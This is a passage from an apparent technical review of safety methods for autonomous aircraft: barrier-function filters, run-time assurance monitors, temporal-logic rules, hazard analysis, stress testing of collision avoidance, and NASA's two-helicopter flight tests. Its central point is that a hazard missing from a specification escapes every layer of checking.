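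A real aircraft could also climb or slow down. But a test may reserve a block of altitude for each aircraft, and every aircraft has a minimum speed, so it may not be able to do either. An engineer has to decide beforehand which limit the software should break if it can't meet them all, because the software can't rank them itself. Crossing the edge of a reserved area, for example, is usually better than hitting a nearby aircraft.

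Limited control authority can cause a similar failure with only one constraint. An aircraft flying at 100 knots straight at a fence covers 169 feet per second. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the first-order condition doesn't restrict the aircraft until it is about 1,690 feet from the fence. At a gentle turn rate of 3 degrees per second, it needs about 3,220 feet to turn parallel to the fence. If it can't turn harder than that, it will cross the fence whatever the filter commands once the condition applies. Molnar and colleagues put no formal limits on the commands. They tuned the settings until the commands looked reasonable in simulation, and they note that simply capping the commands would lose the guarantee.

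One answer is to define safety by an escape that the aircraft can actually fly. Engineers choose a backup manoeuvre, such as a level turn, that respects the limits on the controls. They also choose a small backup set of states, described by $h_b \ge 0$, in which the aircraft can remain safely for as long as it keeps following the backup controller. Let $\phi_b(\tau, x)$ be the state that the aircraft would reach after $\tau$ seconds if it started the backup manoeuvre now. The new safety function is

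$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{ h_b(\phi_b(T,x)),\ \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} h(\phi_b(\tau,x)) \right\}.$$

The function is non-negative if the manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within every limit for the next $T$ seconds and finish in the backup set. For the aircraft flying straight at the fence, the function reaches zero at about 3,220 feet, when the turn will still work.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use this function in the filter they flew on the X-62. Instead of solving for the nearest safe command, they mix the desired command with the backup command,

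$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_d + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta_0 \max(0,\,h_I)},$$

where the constant $\beta_0$ sets how early the backup begins to take effect. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot or controller has almost full authority. At the limit, $\lambda$ is one and the backup takes over. Mixing two commands that both respect the aircraft's roll-rate and g limits gives a third that does so too.

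The method is limited by its backup manoeuvre. If the backup is always a level turn, the filter treats a state as unsafe when that turn would fail, even if a climb would work. The manoeuvre must also keep the aircraft clear of everything nearby. For fences and altitude limits, Singletary and colleagues used a 180-degree level turn, left or right, whichever was shorter. If a fence lies ahead and $h$ omits an aircraft to the right, a filter like this could turn the ownship toward that aircraft when the planner had commanded straight flight.

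Avoiding other aircraft is on their list of future work. It would require an evasive backup manoeuvre, a safety function that includes the distance between the aircraft, and a prediction of the other aircraft's motion over the whole $T$ seconds. Predicting an aircraft's motion is much harder than predicting a fence, because an aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second can turn 60 degrees in 20 seconds.

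### Run-time assurance

A barrier filter is one form of run-time assurance. The older form, called Simplex, doesn't adjust commands but chooses between two controllers. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its switching condition. The monitor predicts where the desired command would take the aircraft in one time step, $\phi_1(x,u_d)$, and then

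$$u = \begin{cases} u_d & \text{if } \phi_1(x,u_d) \in C_S, \\ u_b & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The set $C_S$ must contain only states from which the backup controller can still keep the aircraft safe. If engineers instead include every state with $h \ge 0$, the monitor will switch too late, as in the approach to the fence.

Opinions differ on how much the backup controller must be verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. Another assumes nothing about the backup in advance. The system checks backup trajectories during flight and keeps the last safe one in reserve.

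The standards body ASTM has turned the idea into a practice for manufacturers, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). In it, the untrusted part is a "complex function", which can be a neural network, commercial software with no aviation pedigree, or even a human pilot. Four trusted components surround it. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects whose output reaches the aircraft, and one or more recovery functions supply a safe alternative.

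The practice separates the limit the aircraft must never break from the threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap between them has to cover everything from sensor delay to the end of the recovery. If two aircraft close at 100 feet per second, and detection and recovery together take eight seconds, a 1,500-foot limit needs a threshold of up to 2,300 feet. A larger gap causes more false alarms, and the practice tells designers to specify an acceptable rate for them and to prevent rapid switching between the controllers.

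The most important part of F3269 for missing hazards is its definition of coverage. Designers work out the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and the set in which some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Coverage is the overlap of the two. Under the practice, the system bounds the aircraft's behaviour only inside that overlap, and designers must not use the system anywhere else. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the revision of the practice, explains that designers can deal with a gap either by building another monitor or recovery function or by forbidding operation there.

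Strictly applied, this rule would forbid flying beside a chase aircraft that nobody entered in the data, because no monitor can detect a turn toward it and the flight is therefore outside coverage. But designers first have to describe the conditions in which they expect to operate. If they list only speeds, altitudes and distances from the fence, the description leaves out the second aircraft, and the calculation will show no gap in coverage.

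Run-time assurance already has a strong record against one hazard, collision with the ground. Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credits it with saving 13 pilots since the fleet began to receive it in 2014. The ground is an easy hazard to handle this way because it doesn't move and everyone remembers to list it.

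### A turning rule in temporal logic

Barrier functions suit limits on where an aircraft is. A test procedure also has rules about what a crew does and in what order, which can be written in temporal logic. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including $\mathbf{G}$ for "at every moment" and $\mathbf{O}$ for "at some earlier moment".

"Do not turn toward an aircraft within range $D$" becomes

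$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(d < D \ \rightarrow\ \omega \sin\beta \le \varepsilon\big).$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the neighbouring aircraft. The rest of the formula is the turning limit given earlier, where $\beta$ is the neighbour's bearing and $\omega$ is the turn rate. It also includes a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, because no aircraft holds its heading perfectly.

Every symbol in the rule is something the system has to measure or know:

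| What the monitor needs | Where it comes from | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ | Both aircraft's positions | An old report can make a close aircraft seem far away |
| Bearing $\beta$ | Both positions and the ownship's heading | The sign can flip when the neighbour is almost straight ahead or behind |
| Turn rate $\omega$ | The ownship's own sensors | A gust or a small correction looks like the start of a turn |
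| Which aircraft count | A list, or every tracked aircraft | An aircraft with no track never triggers the rule |

Old position reports can keep the rule from applying when it should. Suppose two aircraft are flying abreast at 100 knots, 1,000 feet apart. If the latest report of the neighbour's position is 10 seconds old and the software treats it as current, the neighbour appears 1,690 feet further back than it is, and the calculated distance is 1,960 feet. With $D$ at 1,500 feet, the rule doesn't apply, and the monitor allows a turn.

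The aircraft with no track is a worse case. The rule has the form "if an aircraft is within range, then do not turn toward it", which counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. Without a track, the "if" part never comes true, so a log of the flight would show perfect compliance even if the planner turned toward the aircraft.

Turn rate is easy to measure, and the only difficulty is deciding how long a turn must last to count as a violation. Engineers could set the threshold at two seconds of turning toward the neighbour. At 100 knots and 3 degrees per second, the ownship turns 6 degrees in that time but moves only about 18 feet sideways, so the delay does little harm. To prevent the turn, however, the monitor has to check the command before the aircraft follows it. It could also check the bank angle, which has to reach about 15 degrees for that turn.

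Flying straight always satisfies the turning rule, so a filter enforcing that rule alone always has an acceptable command. But two aircraft on converging straight courses can obey the rule and still collide, so it has to be combined with a separation rule, and the rules can then conflict. If the neighbour drifts in from the right while a fence blocks the left, the ownship's only way out may be a turn behind the neighbour, which begins as a turn toward it.

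Rules about sequence need memory as well as sensors. NASA's rule that the helicopters could be inside the separation standard only after a planner manoeuvre had begun, and only while moving apart, looks like this:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(d < D_s \ \rightarrow\ (\mathbf{O}\,m \,\wedge\, dd/dt > 0)\big),$$

where $D_s$ is the standard and $m$ is true when the crew starts the manoeuvre. The position and velocity of the two helicopters don't reveal whether $m$ has happened, so the monitor has to store it and clear it before the next encounter.

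*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) adds a monitor state, which records progress through the rule, to the physical state. At each step, the software simulates a proposed series of future commands and checks whether it ends in a combined state that a backup controller can hold. If so, the software stores the series. Otherwise, it flies the last stored series and hands control to the backup permanently. The proof covers a system that starts in the safe region and behaves exactly as its model predicts.

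### Constraints on learned controllers

Engineers can also bring constraints into training. In constrained reinforcement learning, the controller maximises its expected reward while it keeps an expected cost within a budget $B$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le B.$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller's policy, its rule for choosing commands, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at each step. A common method multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The training algorithm raises the weight when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the average is under. Unlike a fixed penalty, this method doesn't require designers to guess how many seconds of flight time a close pass is worth.

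The constraint applies to an average, though. If an episode has a cost of 1 when it includes a close pass and 0 otherwise, a budget of 0.01 permits a close pass in one episode out of a hundred. The average is also over simulated episodes, and somebody has to write $c_t$, so the planner won't learn to avoid a hazard that is missing from the simulator or the cost, just as it wouldn't with an ordinary reward.

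Shielding restricts each action instead of the average. Engineers write a rule, often in temporal logic, and build a simplified model of how the aircraft and its surroundings can move. From these they compute which actions in each state would let the aircraft keep following the rule indefinitely, and the shield blocks the others. For the turning rule, the shield would block right turns whenever a tracked aircraft was within range on the right.

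A shield can operate in training, in flight or both. If it operates in training, the controller never experiences the consequences of a forbidden turn, so it may not learn to avoid one. Safety in flight then depends on the shield being present and operating on the same aircraft as in training. Designers can penalize the controller each time the shield steps in, which encourages it to stay away from the boundary on its own.

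An algorithm can use demonstrations to find constraints that nobody wrote down. It assumes that the demonstrators pursued a known goal, such as a quick route, while obeying unknown constraints. When a pilot repeatedly takes a slower route for no known reason, the algorithm infers that something ruled out the faster one. It then searches for the constraint that makes the recorded flights most probable.

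Inferring rules from recorded flights is attractive for test procedures because experienced crews follow many rules they would never think to tell an engineer. But the recordings have to include flights where turning toward the neighbouring aircraft would have been quicker and the pilot chose not to. If all the waypoints were on the other side, the flights can't show whether the pilot was following a rule. The recordings also have to include the neighbour's position. Without it, the algorithm might conclude that pilots must never turn right, which fits the data but is wrong as soon as the aircraft change sides.

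Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly. Most run-time assurance monitors check physical safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier filters concentrate on collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is feasible. It proposes also checking high-level commands against the mission, including whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A briefed test procedure belongs at the mission level, but engineers would also have to write it into the monitor.

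### The omission moves to the specification

All of these methods give conditional guarantees. A barrier filter guarantees, roughly, that $h_i \ge 0$ for every hazard $i$ on the list if the aircraft starts in the safe set, the model is accurate, the measurements are good enough and an acceptable command always exists. The guarantee doesn't cover an aircraft $k$ that isn't on the list, because the filter's calculation doesn't include that aircraft's position. The planner's calculation didn't include it either.

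Once the aircraft is listed, the system still has to sense it. In the turning example, the stale report switched off a correctly written rule. The model also has to be right. Singletary and colleagues state that their assurances depend on the model they chose, and in flight the measured g-load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the modelled ones. An extra margin can absorb that kind of error, but a margin around the listed aircraft doesn't protect against an unlisted one.

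So the original problem can recur with a filter. A team that left a test procedure out of the planner's configuration may well leave it out of the filter's specification too, because it is working from the same assumptions.

Engineers who favour run-time assurance argue, with good reason, that a missing rule is much easier to find in the specification than in the planner. A planner may score more than a thousand candidate paths before each suggestion, and a neural network has no list of rules to read. A specification might be four functions on one page, and a test pilot who reads them can see that they cover a fence, a floor, a ceiling and an intruder, and ask why the chase aircraft is missing. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who called it "using simplicity to control complexity".

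Aviation practice supports the reply in two further ways. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement in which a simple monitor meets the strictest assurance level and the complex function beside it meets a lower one, so verification effort goes where it is most likely to succeed. ASTM also intends for manufacturers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. A bound that people have reviewed carefully can then stay in force even if the planner changes every month.

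However, this simplicity is hard to preserve. Fenn and colleagues warn that basic range checks may not be enough to judge whether a machine-learning function's output is safe in context, and that additional monitoring makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify. The turning rule, for example, fits on one line, but checking it requires tracking, time stamps, a tolerance and a decision about which aircraft count.

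A separate specification also needs separate information. If the monitor and the planner read the same traffic list, neither will account for an aircraft missing from it. A monitor with its own radar could catch the missing aircraft, and so could a reviewer who starts from the day's flight plan rather than the software's settings.

The reply is right about review but weaker on completeness. People are better at finding a mistake in a four-line specification than at noticing that it needs a fifth line. Keeping the specification short makes the missing line easier to find only for someone who looks for it.

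Engineers can reduce the dependence on a complete list by bounding the ownship's movement. If two aircraft fly parallel lines 1,000 feet apart and each stays within 200 feet of its own line, they can't come closer than 600 feet, whether or not either appears in the other's data. The function is $h = 200 - |y|$, where $y$ is the ownship's sideways distance from its line in feet, and the monitor needs only the ownship's position and velocity. During a turn at 3 degrees per second, the monitor would have to start turning the aircraft back within about five seconds, even if the aircraft could reverse its bank instantly. The separation still depends on the other crew staying on their own line, and a planner confined to a 400-foot corridor has almost no routes to choose from. The bound suits legs flown in formation or with a chase aircraft better than runs that test route planning.

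## Finding gaps before flight: hazard analysis and simulation

Engineers can add a constraint to a planner, a training reward or a run-time assurance monitor only after somebody notices it is missing. Test teams can find missing constraints on the ground in two main ways. They can work through the design on paper and ask when each command would be dangerous, or run the software in a simulator and search for flights that end badly.

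### From losses to requirements

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for analysing hazards on paper. It treats accidents as the result of interactions between people, software and machines, which can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to the neural-network wingman introduced earlier, which follows a crewed lead aircraft. The paper analysed a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", to produce a list of safety requirements before anyone built the system.

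In Have Leash, the network flies the wingman from some distance away into formation with the lead, a maneuver pilots call a rejoin. A run-time assurance filter keeps the wingman from getting too close to the lead or leaving a geofence. The wingman would be the X-62 or a modified Learjet. Both have an envelope monitor that returns control to the safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds a limit, such as one on airspeed, roll rate or g-load.

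The analysis begins with losses that nobody involved will accept. Have Leash lists five: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission. The analysts then identify hazards, which are conditions that can lead to a loss. They list six, including loss of control and loss of minimum separation from another aircraft or terrain. They restate each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "the aircraft shall satisfy minimum separation requirements".

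The next step is the control structure, a diagram of the commands and information that pass between people and systems. In Have Leash, it connects a ground station, the lead, the wingman and other aircraft, with 17 more signals inside the wingman. The team learned from the analysis that it needed more signals than it had planned, including one to show the crew what the network was doing.

For each signal, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to send it, not to send it, to send it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Each answer is an unsafe control action. The analysts then write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen, and requirements to prevent it.

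If the method were applied to the two aircraft flying side by side, the loss would be a collision and the hazard would be too little separation. The planner's command to turn is unsafe when another aircraft is alongside in that direction. One causal scenario is that the planner's traffic list doesn't include that aircraft. The requirement could be to list the aircraft, to block such turns or to have the safety pilot watch for them. Because no step depends on something having broken, the method can find this gap, which an analysis limited to component failures would probably miss.

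### What the wingman study found

Some of the unsafe actions that Hobbs and colleagues derived concern the network, but many concern the people and the safety software around it:

| Unsafe control action | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a loss of separation | Its training did not consider the safety constraints | Penalise such commands in training, or train with run-time assurance running |
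| The filter sends an unsafe command | Somebody entered the wrong separation distance or geofence | Make the units obvious and check that the values are reasonable |
| The filter doesn't correct an unsafe command | The crew switched it off, then on again when already too close | Warn the crew before they switch it back on |
| The lead sends no position report at close range | A system error or a data dropout | Alert the lead's pilot and follow a contingency plan |
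| The safety pilot takes over too early | The pilot doesn't know the automatic limits well | Brief those limits before every test |

The scope was narrow, covering only the time from when the crew switched the network on until they switched it off, in daylight and good weather, with a lead that flew planned manoeuvres. A fixed altitude band removed the ground as a hazard. The only nearby traffic would be a chase aircraft taking photographs from an unspecified "safe distance".

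The hazard analysis covered loss of separation from "other aircraft", but the filter's separation bound, the distance function given earlier, covered only the lead. The diagram has a possible route for data about the chase aircraft, but the formula doesn't include that aircraft, so the filter could turn toward it to avoid the lead. The plan relied on distance, radio contact and the safety pilot to prevent a collision with the chase aircraft, which may be reasonable for one test.

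Hobbs and colleagues also wrote four "soft" constraints, which describe how the wingman should fly but aren't enforced by the filter. Within 500 feet of the lead, measured horizontally, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. Within the same range, the wingman should be no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can see it. Between 100 and 300 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet per second and avoid abrupt climbs, accelerations and high-g turns toward the lead. The formula for this last rule contains only the difference between the two aircraft's horizontal velocities, so it omits the climbs and the g-load.

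The fourth concerns jet wash, the disturbed air behind the lead. Passing through it quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. The analysts approximated it as the lead's path over the last 60 seconds (5 nautical miles at 300 knots), with a 50-foot exclusion zone around it. They call this model an oversimplification. A real wake also sinks and drifts with the wind. They put jet wash outside the filter's scope and made the safety pilot responsible for watching for it.

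By the end, the safety pilot has many duties. The pilot flies the aircraft to the range and between test points, keeps the lead in sight, watches all four soft constraints, backs up the filter on separation and the geofence, and compares the instruments with the view outside. If other traffic comes close, the pilot takes control. A pilot who becomes distracted or loses sight of the lead for too long should end the run. The pilot must also know that the filter does not protect the soft constraints. Giving all these duties to one person is a weakness of the plan, and the study itself lists an overloaded pilot as a likely cause of trouble.

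### Who has to be at the table

Analysts using STPA ask when a turn would be unsafe, but to answer, someone has to know that a second aircraft will be alongside and that the crews have agreed not to turn toward each other. Hobbs and colleagues drew a list of likely causes from interviews with stakeholders. One was that the wingman might manoeuvre in a way the lead didn't expect. A programmer who had only the network's inputs and outputs would have had little reason to think of it.

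A long list of requirements doesn't show that the right people were present either. Much of the study's appendix repeats one template for each item in the lead's position report, and some entries still contain wording meant for other items. For instance, if the lead finds an unreasonable value for its remaining fuel, it must report it as an invalid "orientation rate". Many other entries end with an instruction to follow an appropriate contingency plan, and the study acknowledges that writing those plans is a substantial task. It describes the requirements as work in progress, so the errors matter less than they would in a finished document, but they show how people can fill in every box in an analysis table without thinking hard about each one.

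However, the method costs little compared with flying, and it works before there is any software to run. A chase pilot who spends an afternoon with the diagram could notice the aircraft it leaves out. In practice, though, chase pilots often join a test after the engineers have configured the planner.

### Searching for the worst failure

Simulation can reveal a failure even if no one foresaw the exact sequence of events that leads to it. The simplest approach is to run many random flights and count the failures, but a mature system fails so rarely that this can use a lot of computing time and find none.

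Falsification replaces the random draws with a search. Engineers write the rule that the aircraft should obey in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. From that rule they compute a score called robustness, which is positive if the flight obeyed the rule, negative if the flight broke it, and near zero if the flight only just obeyed or broke it. If the rule sets a minimum separation $D$, the score is the smallest value of $d(t) - D$ during the flight, where $d(t)$ is the separation at time $t$.

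The rule against turning toward a nearby aircraft gives a slightly longer formula:

$$\rho = \min_t\ \max\left\{\frac{d - D}{D},\ \frac{\varepsilon - \omega\sin\beta}{\omega_0}\right\}.$$

The symbols are the same as in the earlier turning rule, except for $\omega_0$, a reference turn rate that makes the two terms comparable. The formula takes the larger term at each moment because the ownship obeys the rule if the other aircraft is out of range or if the ownship isn't turning toward it. It then takes the value at the worst moment of the flight.

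Suppose the neighbouring aircraft is 1,000 feet to the right, $D$ is 1,500 feet, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 degrees per second and $\omega_0$ is 3. In straight flight the terms are −0.33 and 0.17, so the score at that moment is 0.17. A right turn at 3 degrees per second changes the second term to −0.83 and the score to −0.33, which is a violation.

The search varies whatever the engineers allow, such as the wind, the waypoints or the other aircraft's path, and keeps the changes that lower the score. It stops when the score falls below zero. Almost any algorithm can propose the changes, and *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses language models.

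These searches are now good at finding violations of the rules they are given. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports a method that found violations in 33 of 37 benchmark problems. One benchmark is an F-16 whose only specification is that its altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds. A controller could meet that specification and still collide with another aircraft. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that people must write the specifications for falsification by hand.

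### Searching for the likeliest failure

The worst failure is not always worth knowing about. No collision avoidance system can save an aircraft if a neighbour swerves into it at the last second, and a search that can choose any behaviour for the neighbour will soon find that swerve. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable way to fail. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the simulation, it solves

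$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E,$$

where $E$ is the set of failures and $p$ is a model of how likely each disturbance is. A reinforcement learning algorithm plays the adversary and chooses the disturbances. It receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. At the end it receives a bonus if the flight failed. If the flight didn't fail, it loses points in proportion to how far apart the aircraft stayed, which tells it whether it is getting closer.

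In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing. They had only a compiled program and couldn't read its internal state, so their algorithm controlled the simulator's random numbers. It could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same numbers from the start.

A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of US radar data, found near mid-air collisions in 18. A search of 100 encounters between three aircraft found them in 25. Ordinary random simulation found none in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

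The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the algorithm then searched for ways to cause it, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. In random simulation of nearly six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision about 1.7 times in 10,000. The search is useful because it shows how failures happen. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so a pilot told to climb began the climb from below the other aircraft.

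One of the three-aircraft failures resembles the problem of a planner that works as designed. ACAS X systems coordinate in pairs which aircraft will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while the others go around it. In some encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none gained vertical separation as they converged. The development team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

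Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side to find encounters that ended in a near-collision under ACAS X but not under its predecessor, TCAS. They kept 27,000 flights from 2,700 starting positions and found 28 such encounters. When they searched for near-collisions that happened under TCAS but not ACAS X, they found 39. In one of the 28, the aircraft were heading away from each other at first, then turned toward each other ever more tightly. ACAS X told the pilots to cross in altitude only nine seconds before the near-collision, while TCAS acted earlier and prevented it. The researchers were unsure whether real aircraft could ever reach the positions where this encounter began.

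The method is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships' systems. The method tends to settle on one failure and miss the others, which *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) tries to correct by sampling from the whole range of likely failures. A search that finds no failure also doesn't prove that none is possible. When Lee's algorithm found no near mid-air collision, the researchers couldn't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one.

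### Recent tests of learned controllers

Recent work on learned controllers has concentrated on disturbances the designers had anticipated. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) lets an adversary alter the simulated aerodynamics while a controller follows a curved path. Over 1,000 trials per configuration, the learned controller outperformed a conventional one on every measure. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (2026) corrupts the satellite positions that small drones use to stay apart, at rates from zero to 100 per cent, and counts near mid-air collisions over 100 simulated episodes.

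Other projects use temporal logic or faster searches. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) combines a learned F-16 controller with a temporal-logic monitor and a shield in simulation. Detailed simulation is slow, so *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) trains a fast approximate model to predict how close a drone will come to obstacles, then runs only the most promising tests in the full simulator. The approach ranked first in the 2024 and 2025 editions of a drone-testing competition and second in 2026.

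This evidence is useful for wind, bad data and modelling errors but much less useful for a missing aircraft, because in each case the designers chose the list of things that could go wrong.

### When the simulator has the same gap

Engineers often build the simulation from the same documents they use to configure the planner. If they didn't think of the chase aircraft when they wrote the traffic list, they probably left it out of the simulator too. The planner can then make the same turn in a million simulated flights without coming near another aircraft.

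In the ACAS X study, the simulated sensors had no noise, every aircraft was visible to the others and carried the same collision avoidance system, and every pilot obeyed each advisory exactly after a fixed delay. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder, so systems that rely on transponders can't detect them. The starting positions in a simulation can also hide a type of failure. The three-aircraft encounters all began with the aircraft evenly spaced on a circle and heading for its centre, and Lee and colleagues say this is why they saw no failures from high turn rates in those encounters.

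Training environments can be simpler still. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes an open-source environment in which an F-16 flies down a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long. In the default task, the sensors measure only the distance to the walls, and touching a wall resets the run. Users can add other aircraft, but a controller trained only on the default task has never encountered one.

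A simulator can also leave out something that human operators do. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), the controller's inputs at first included the time since the engagement began. In flight, the software ran continuously while an operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, a routine test procedure that the training didn't include. This time input rose far above any value used in training, and the aircraft behaved unpredictably.

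The situation is better if the aircraft is missing from the controller's inputs but present in the simulator. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) describes a learned controller that, to keep its decisions simple, considers only aircraft that will reach the next bottleneck before its own aircraft does. It therefore ignores a neighbour that is alongside but slightly slower. The simulation still includes that neighbour, so engineers can measure how close the two aircraft come.

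### Procedures as separate checks

Engineers can test whether a planner follows a rule even if the planner was never given that rule. They can record the true position of every simulated aircraft and run a separate program, called a test oracle, that checks for turns toward a neighbouring aircraft. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing learned controllers, keeps the test scenario separate from the oracle that checks the outcome.

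The check finds the turn only if the neighbour is in the simulation:

| Neighbouring aircraft in the simulator | Turning rule written as a check | What happens when the planner turns toward the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The check reports a violation |
| Yes | No | The run passes, unless the turn also breaks another rule that somebody coded |
| No | Yes | The run passes, because the check has no distance to measure |
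| No | No | The run passes |

Engineers in other fields already write checks of this kind. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) expresses controllers' procedures in temporal logic and compares their instructions to an aircraft with what surveillance shows it did. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) searches for cases where a learned ship planner breaks its rules and adds those cases to the training set, so the checks also help to repair the planner.

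An engineer who didn't configure the planner can help keep the simulator from sharing the planner's gaps by building the scenarios from the test card and including every aircraft that will take off that day. The card lists the aircraft and the rules even if the planner is configured incorrectly, so a chase aircraft missing from the planner's traffic list will still appear in the simulator, and the check will catch a turn toward it. This doesn't help with rules that crews follow but never write down, or with faults in the real equipment, such as the broadcast dropouts that NASA discovered only in flight.

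There is also a limit to how much of a procedure anyone can code. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) notes that the UK's Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words and that many of the rules can be read in more than one way, and it concludes that formalising all of them isn't practical. A test card is much shorter, so this is less of a problem for a single test.

Some rules are still hard to check in simulation. "Keep the lead in sight" depends on what the pilot can see, so in Have Leash the height rule serves as a partial substitute. Hobbs and colleagues add that the view from the Learjet also depends on which side the safety pilot sits, usually the left. A simulated run could therefore pass the height check with the lead on the right, where the pilot might not have been able to see it.

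## Flight tests of planners against a second aircraft

NASA's team ran its encounters in a simulator before flying them with the two helicopters, so the flights are a good test of what the work on the ground missed.

### Building up to two aircraft

The campaign ran in six phases from March 2022 to October 2023. Each phase added equipment or made the tests harder, and the team tried to fix the problems it found before starting the next phase.

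| Date | Aircraft | Flights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | S-76B | 2 | Try Sikorsky's automation and the ways to switch it off |
| August 2022 | S-76B | 4 | Follow timed routes in wind |
| November 2022 | S-76B | 2 | Check repairs, mainly to the data link |
| February 2023 | Black Hawk | 1 | Repeat the route-following with the second helicopter |
| June 2023 | Both | 3 | Fly the first encounters |
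| October 2023 | Both, except on the last flight | 13 | Test the avoidance software in full |

On one of the first flights, the crew set a waypoint too close for the helicopter to reach, to test the automation's protections. Later flights measured how precisely a helicopter could follow a timed route. Baccheschi and colleagues report that NASA's middleware typically kept the S-76B within 50 feet sideways and 30 feet vertically of its path, and within one second of its start time, even in a 25-knot wind gusting to about 40.

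The encounters needed that precision because two helicopters crossing at right angles at 100 knots each close at about 240 feet per second. If one is 2.5 seconds early or late, the distance between them can be wrong by 600 feet, and some runs had a planned miss distance of 600 feet or less.

The first three flights with both helicopters took place in June 2023. Smoke from Canadian wildfires cut one short, and the other two produced only two completed encounters, both using the planner. The team didn't fly ACAS-Xr, because ground tests had revealed a problem with its connection to the middleware. They considered an extra set of flights to test it before October but decided to rely on further ground tests.

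The decision worked out, but it removed a step from the build-up. ACAS-Xr first flew against a real intruder in the final phase, when the team was already collecting its main results. On the first day, problems forced the crews to abandon the planned runs and fly low-speed ones by hand, and the same happened two days later.

### Steering two helicopters into a conflict

Pilots could set up the slowest encounters by hand. For the rest, the middleware flew both helicopters.

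An engineer in the ground station sent each helicopter a waiting orbit and the encounter number. Once both helicopters were circling steadily, the pilots pressed a button to release them. The two copies of the middleware then set a shared start time over the data link, and each brought its helicopter to its start point at that time, on the right track and at the right speed. From there the helicopters followed their planned routes until ACAS-Xr issued an advisory or the pilot accepted a new route from the planner, AOP.

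Wind complicated this because the planner's test cards specified airspeed, and wind changes an aircraft's ground speed. The planner team therefore prepared hundreds of route files for different winds, and the engineer picked the set that matched the wind the middleware had measured.

The middleware is a real example of software that steers an aircraft toward its neighbour while working correctly, because it was designed to create conflicts. But it had both aircraft's routes and the planned gap between them. The main danger was a timing error or a lost message, and the crews and the ground station were watching for both.

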